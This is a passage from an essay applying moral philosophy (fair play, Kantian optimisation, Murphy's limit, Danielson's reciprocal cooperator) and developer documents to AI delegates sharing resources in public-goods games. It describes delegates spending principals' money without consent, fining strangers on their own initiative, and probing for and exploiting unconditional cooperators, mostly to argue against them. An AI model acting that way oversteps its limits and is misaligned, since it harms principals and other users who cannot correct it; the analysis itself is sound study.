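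Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one with probability q, and both players defect in every other encounter. If a share r of the population is constrained, then with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs constraint earns more if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

p must be more than 2.5 times q if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times q if only a tenth is. Delegates that can check one another's policies might achieve ratios that high. On an anonymous service, a delegate can't tell its partners apart, so p and q are about equal and the argument gives it no reason to cooperate.

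Derek Parfit objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. This objection is a serious problem for a person, who has to follow through after the other side has already cooperated. It matters less for an AI delegate, because the principal chooses the policy and the program carries it out.

Gauthier's argument bases morality on mutual advantage, so it also leaves out people who have nothing to offer in return, as he accepted. If agents divide a clinic's appointments among themselves, a patient without an agent has nothing to trade and, on this view, little claim on the agents.

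The principle of fair play rests on what people owe each other rather than on what benefits them. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls added that the arrangement must be just and that people must have accepted its benefits voluntarily.

Robert Nozick replied in 1974 with an example in which a neighbourhood sets up a public address system and each resident spends a day entertaining the others on it. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up your day, since people can't create a debt by handing out benefits nobody asked for.

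A. John Simmons later distinguished accepting a benefit, which a person does willingly and knowingly, from merely receiving it. An agent that draws on a shared battery is taking something, so Nozick's story doesn't fit well. But the principal may not know that the battery is shared, or that the neighbours are limiting their own use. A developer who wants to rely on the fair-play argument should therefore tell principals what their agents are taking, and from whom.

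Fair play doesn't support the zero-tolerance rule, under which a delegate stops contributing because of one free-rider. The duty is owed to those who have done their part, and one free-rider doesn't cancel it. In the four-player game, a delegate following this rule leaves each of the two people who did their part with 8 fewer tokens. But deterrence may require the rule, since only zero tolerance keeps free-riders out, so the two arguments for conditional cooperation conflict here.

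### What if everyone did the same?

The usual moral argument for unconditional cooperation is to ask what would happen if everyone free-rode. People seem to reason this way. Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge someone who wanted to use a powerful new fishing hook that would empty a lake if many people used it. Participants judged this more harshly when more other people were interested in using the hook, although that one person's fishing would have the same effect either way.

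The economist John Roemer turned the idea into a method of choosing called Kantian optimisation. Each player asks which action they would want everyone to take, counting only their own payoff. In the earlier example of two households, each unit is worth 60 points minus the total taken, so if both households take x units, each earns x(60 − 2x) points. This payoff is highest when each takes 15 units and earns 450 points.

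The method puts the first household at a disadvantage when the neighbour reasons differently. A selfish neighbour who expects the first household to take 15 units will take 22.5 and earn about 506 points, while the first household earns about 338. Roemer ties this kind of cooperation to trust that others will reason in the same way. Copies of one model with the same instructions come closer to justifying that trust than strangers do, because they will often reach the same decision.

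Universalising also doesn't favour unconditional cooperation over conditional cooperation. One can just as easily want everyone to follow the rule "Contribute as long as the others do", and the two policies lead to different behaviour only when some people defect. Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism allows for defectors, because it judges moral rules by what would happen if about 90% of people accepted them.

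Suppose nine delegates in ten use a developer's default and the tenth always free-rides. In random groups of four, groups earn about 123 tokens a round on average if the default is to contribute unconditionally. With a zero-tolerance default, cooperation continues past the first round only in groups without a free-rider, and average group earnings in later rounds are about 111 tokens. However, the unconditional default is better for the group only as long as users keep it, and a user who switches from it to free-riding gains 12 tokens a round. Switching from the zero-tolerance default to free-riding loses a user nearly 9 tokens a round.

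Liam Murphy objects to asking people to make up for others who don't do their share. On his view of beneficence, the duty to do good, nobody has to sacrifice so much that they end up worse off than if everyone complied. In the four-player game, full compliance leaves each player with 32 tokens. If one of the others free-rides, a delegate that contributes nothing earns 36, so it has to give only 6.7 tokens, which lowers its earnings to 32. If two free-ride, it earns 28 at most and owes nothing.

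The table applies three principles to the four-player game. It assumes that the other contributors keep giving 20, and that the duty of fair play lasts as long as contributors are better off with the arrangement than without it.

| Tokens the delegate should contribute if | 3 others contribute | 2 others contribute | 1 other contributes | Nobody else contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives what it would want everyone to give | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
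| It follows fair play | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| It follows Murphy's limit | 20 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |

In this game, Murphy's view is a form of conditional cooperation, though it is often taken as a defence of doing one's share regardless of others. The view is also unstable, because if the two remaining contributors apply the same limit and cut their contributions to 6.7, the delegate no longer owes anything.

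Critics of Murphy imagine two bystanders and two drowning children, and argue that if one bystander walks away, the other must save both. A collective-risk dilemma can be similar. In the earlier example, five players each gain by paying a little extra to cover a sixth player's shortfall. Murphy's limit applies only to what duty requires, so a delegate may still pay the extra for its principal's sake.

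### Taking advantage of unconditional cooperators

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that could examine one another before playing a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that Gauthier's constrained maximiser is too generous, because it cooperates with players who would have cooperated anyway. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates with a partner only if doing so is needed to secure the partner's cooperation. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators, gaining 2 points from each.

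Delegates that can't read each other's programs would have to find such partners by trial. Suppose a delegate in a 20-round game defects once, cooperates in the next round while it watches the response, and then exploits any partner that didn't retaliate. Compared with cooperating in every round, it gains 38 points against an unconditional cooperator and loses 1 against tit-for-tat. If all other partners play tit-for-tat, the test raises the delegate's average score when more than one partner in 39 is an unconditional cooperator. If they all play grim trigger, the delegate loses 37 points against each of them, and the test raises its average score only when about half or more of all partners cooperate unconditionally.

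Danielson's argument also has some moral force. Unconditional cooperators let free-riders benefit, and part of the harm falls on other cooperators. But exploiting unconditional cooperators is an odd remedy, since it adds another free-rider. The principle of fair play also counts against exploiting them, because a person who benefits from someone else's restraint owes restraint in return, whether or not the other person would retaliate.

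Another reply applies only to delegates. In laboratory experiments almost nobody cooperates unconditionally, so a person who does has probably thought about it. A delegate, however, could cooperate unconditionally because its customer never opened the settings page. A program that looks for such delegates would take money from people because they were inattentive or trusted a company's default. Danielson may be right about what a selfish player should do, but a developer who sells such a program may be giving one customer a way to exploit another.

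### Spending someone else's money

A person who follows one of these principles bears any loss personally, but when a delegate follows one, its principal loses the money or access. In American law, human agents must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their role. The American Law Institute's standard summary of that law, the *Restatement of Agency* (2006), treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the duty doesn't bind a program directly. The duty is still a reasonable starting point. An accountant who quietly gave a client's money to a good cause would breach it.

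Much cooperation passes this standard easily. If a delegate contributes because the others will stop otherwise, the principal gets back at least as much as the delegate puts in, so an instruction to look after the principal's interests covers the contribution. A delegate that stays within a service's request limit also gives nothing away, because the principal never had a right to exceed the limit.

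Gifts, however, should require the principal's permission. Many people might let an unconditional delegate lose a few tokens a round for the group's sake, but they should be asked first. A delegate often won't know whether others will return a contribution, so it needs some room for error. A principal could set a budget for this, such as a maximum loss per month, just as people already cap what an assistant may spend on a purchase.

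It is unclear whether accepting a disclosed default counts as consent. Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz (2015) tested a similar default with a German electricity supplier, in a trial with nearly 42,000 households. About 7% of customers chose more expensive green power when they had to tick a box to get it, compared with about 69% when the box was already ticked. Some of the customers who left the box ticked probably wanted green power all along, and others probably didn't care enough to change it, but we can't tell them apart from the uptake alone.

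A developer therefore can't assume that everyone who keeps a cooperative default agrees with it. It could learn more by telling a sample of users what they give up under the default and how it benefits others, then asking them to choose. If nearly all of them accept a small loss, the default is easier to defend for everyone else. If the loss is large or open-ended, the developer should ask each principal directly.

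OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes controls that could let users decide whether their agents cooperate conditionally. Dots are agents that run continuously on a user's behalf. Users define what their dots may do on their own and can write custom rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. A tenant could presumably write a rule about the shared battery, but would first have to realise that the agent faces a choice about it.

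### What people want from their own agent and from others'

Surveys about self-driving cars give some idea of what principals would choose. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016) asked Americans about cars that might have to sacrifice a passenger to save pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet people preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers. Their median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 out of 100 if the government required cars to minimise deaths, and 59 if it did not.

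These were hypothetical questions about life and death, and people would surely resist less over a few tokens or a slower web request. But the pattern is the same as in a public goods game. Each person benefits when other people's machines are considerate and has a reason to want an exception for their own. People may accept a conditional default more easily than an unconditional one, since it requires them to hold back only while others do.

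Principals can't consent on behalf of outsiders. A person may not authorise a delegate to do what they may not do themselves, so an agent that lies to a seller or helps a cartel of pricing programs can't justify this by its loyalty to its principal. Harm to the other users of a shared service is harder to see, because each of them loses so little. Suppose an extra request saves the principal one second and delays 10,000 other users by a millisecond each. Nobody notices the delay, but together they lose ten seconds. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because of such effects, even if no single victim could perceive them. A delegate that checks only whether it is seriously harming somebody would make every one of these requests.

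### May a delegate punish?

The principal's permission isn't enough to justify a fine, because a fine makes someone else poorer. John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that without a government anyone may punish wrongdoers, but he warned that people are biased judges of their own cases. A principal whose neighbour has drained the battery would be judging their own case. If a delegate has only its principal's entitlements, being good at detecting wrongdoing doesn't give it a right to fine strangers.

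A person can supply the missing authority to fine them by agreeing to the rules beforehand, for example when joining an energy community that publishes its penalties. Payments under a contract are easier to justify than fines that destroy money, because they compensate the people harmed by the free-riding and everyone knew the penalties in advance.

Even an agreed fine may fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The fined agent's principal has to pay, but may have asked only for a warm flat and never learned that the agent was emptying the reserve. Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments, which express condemnation, from penalties such as parking tickets. A modest penalty on an unaware principal can make sense because it gives them a reason to check the agent's settings, but it doesn't make sense to condemn them for a default they never saw. If hundreds of customers of one company offend in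 the same way, the complaint should be directed at the company.

A delegate that punishes also puts its own principal at risk. That person pays to impose the fine, suffers any revenge and may have to answer for a mistake, perhaps without knowing that the delegate had fined anyone. Permission to punish should therefore be separate from permission to cooperate, and it should come with a limit on each fine and a record that both principals can read.

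Withdrawing cooperation is more defensible than taking something from the target only when a delegate can withdraw it from the target alone, as by refusing a favour, or when continuing to contribute would achieve nothing. Withdrawal seems milder because it takes nothing that belongs to the target, but withdrawing from a group also hurts the other contributors.

Reporting avoids much of this. A service's operator can check a complaint against its own logs, hear the other side and apply a penalty that users have agreed to. The principal loses almost nothing by reporting and is less likely to face revenge. Reports can still be wrong, and delegates built on one model may all make the same mistake. If a thousand of them mistake a timeout for selfish behavior, their complaints give the operator no more evidence than one complaint would.

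### Developers' documents

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is a long study by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind. Its chapter on cooperation considers assistants that serve their own users faithfully but together produce a result that is worse for everyone. Elsewhere, the study counts an assistant as misaligned if it favours its user at society's expense. The study is research and doesn't commit Google to any behaviour in its products.

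OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that they use to shape their models. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. An agent faces such a situation when it uses a shared resource that its instructions don't mention. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values meant to guide this judgement: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

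If users of a service normally slow down when it is busy, the value of care would give an OpenAI agent a reason to slow down without being told to. If half the other users have stopped slowing down, someone could argue either that the norm still holds or that it has lapsed, and the five values don't settle which is right.

OpenAI is clearer about gifts to the group. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The new Spec also warns against models substituting their own judgement for a person's, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but may not treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as the user's decision. A delegate that sees a worthwhile contribution should therefore ask the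 user before making it.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also reports that OpenAI has moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. According to a Claude model he consulted, this changed nothing in practice, given what users could already do. The change appears to let users tell an agent not to worry about the load it puts on others, as long as no stronger rule forbids the result. Under another addition, a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, which seems to rule out sending a second agent to exceed a request limit.

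Anthropic pays more attention to the people and agents on the other side. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it should follow, from everyone else whose interests it should take into account. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. It should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, though it may withhold information. So a Claude agent could decline to reveal how much power its household needs, but couldn't promise to limit its use and then drain the battery.

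Askell and colleagues come closest to conditional cooperation in what they write about other AI agents. They say Claude should be courteous to agents that maintain basic courtesy, and can treat agents with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial or to have bad intentions. This reciprocity covers manners, but they give no similar rule for money or access. It also isn't obvious whether an agent that only sends too many requests counts as adversarial.

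Both companies deny other agents the authority to give their models orders. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave no authority to instructions in tool outputs or quoted text, and Mowshowitz says the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Anthropic asks Claude to treat such instructions as information. Claude can therefore consider another agent's offer to hold back if Claude does the same, but whether Claude should accept depends on what its principal wants.

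Neither company gives its models much freedom to enforce rules. The 2025 version of the Model Spec barred models from making it their own goal to enforce laws or morality, and gave vigilantism as an example. Anthropic asks Claude, at least for now, to rule out whistleblowing that its principals haven't authorised. A delegate that fined a neighbour on its own initiative would fit badly with either position. Reporting overuse to the operator on the principal's instructions would fit both much better.

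Anthropic does use a repeated-game argument, but to defend honesty. Askell and colleagues argue that because Claude deals with so many people, a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The same reasoning would apply if Claude agents habitually overused shared services, because website owners would soon learn to expect it from all of them. Anthropic also recommends the golden rule, and asking which policies one would want a broader class of agents to follow in the same situation. This last question is close to Roemer's and has the same weakness when the other agents follow a different policy.

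Copies of Claude might have better grounds for reasoning this way. In functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed function and picks the output that would have the best results across every place the function runs. Two copies sharing a battery could then each hold back because the other will probably reach the same conclusion. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that the constitution doesn't explicitly discuss this theory.
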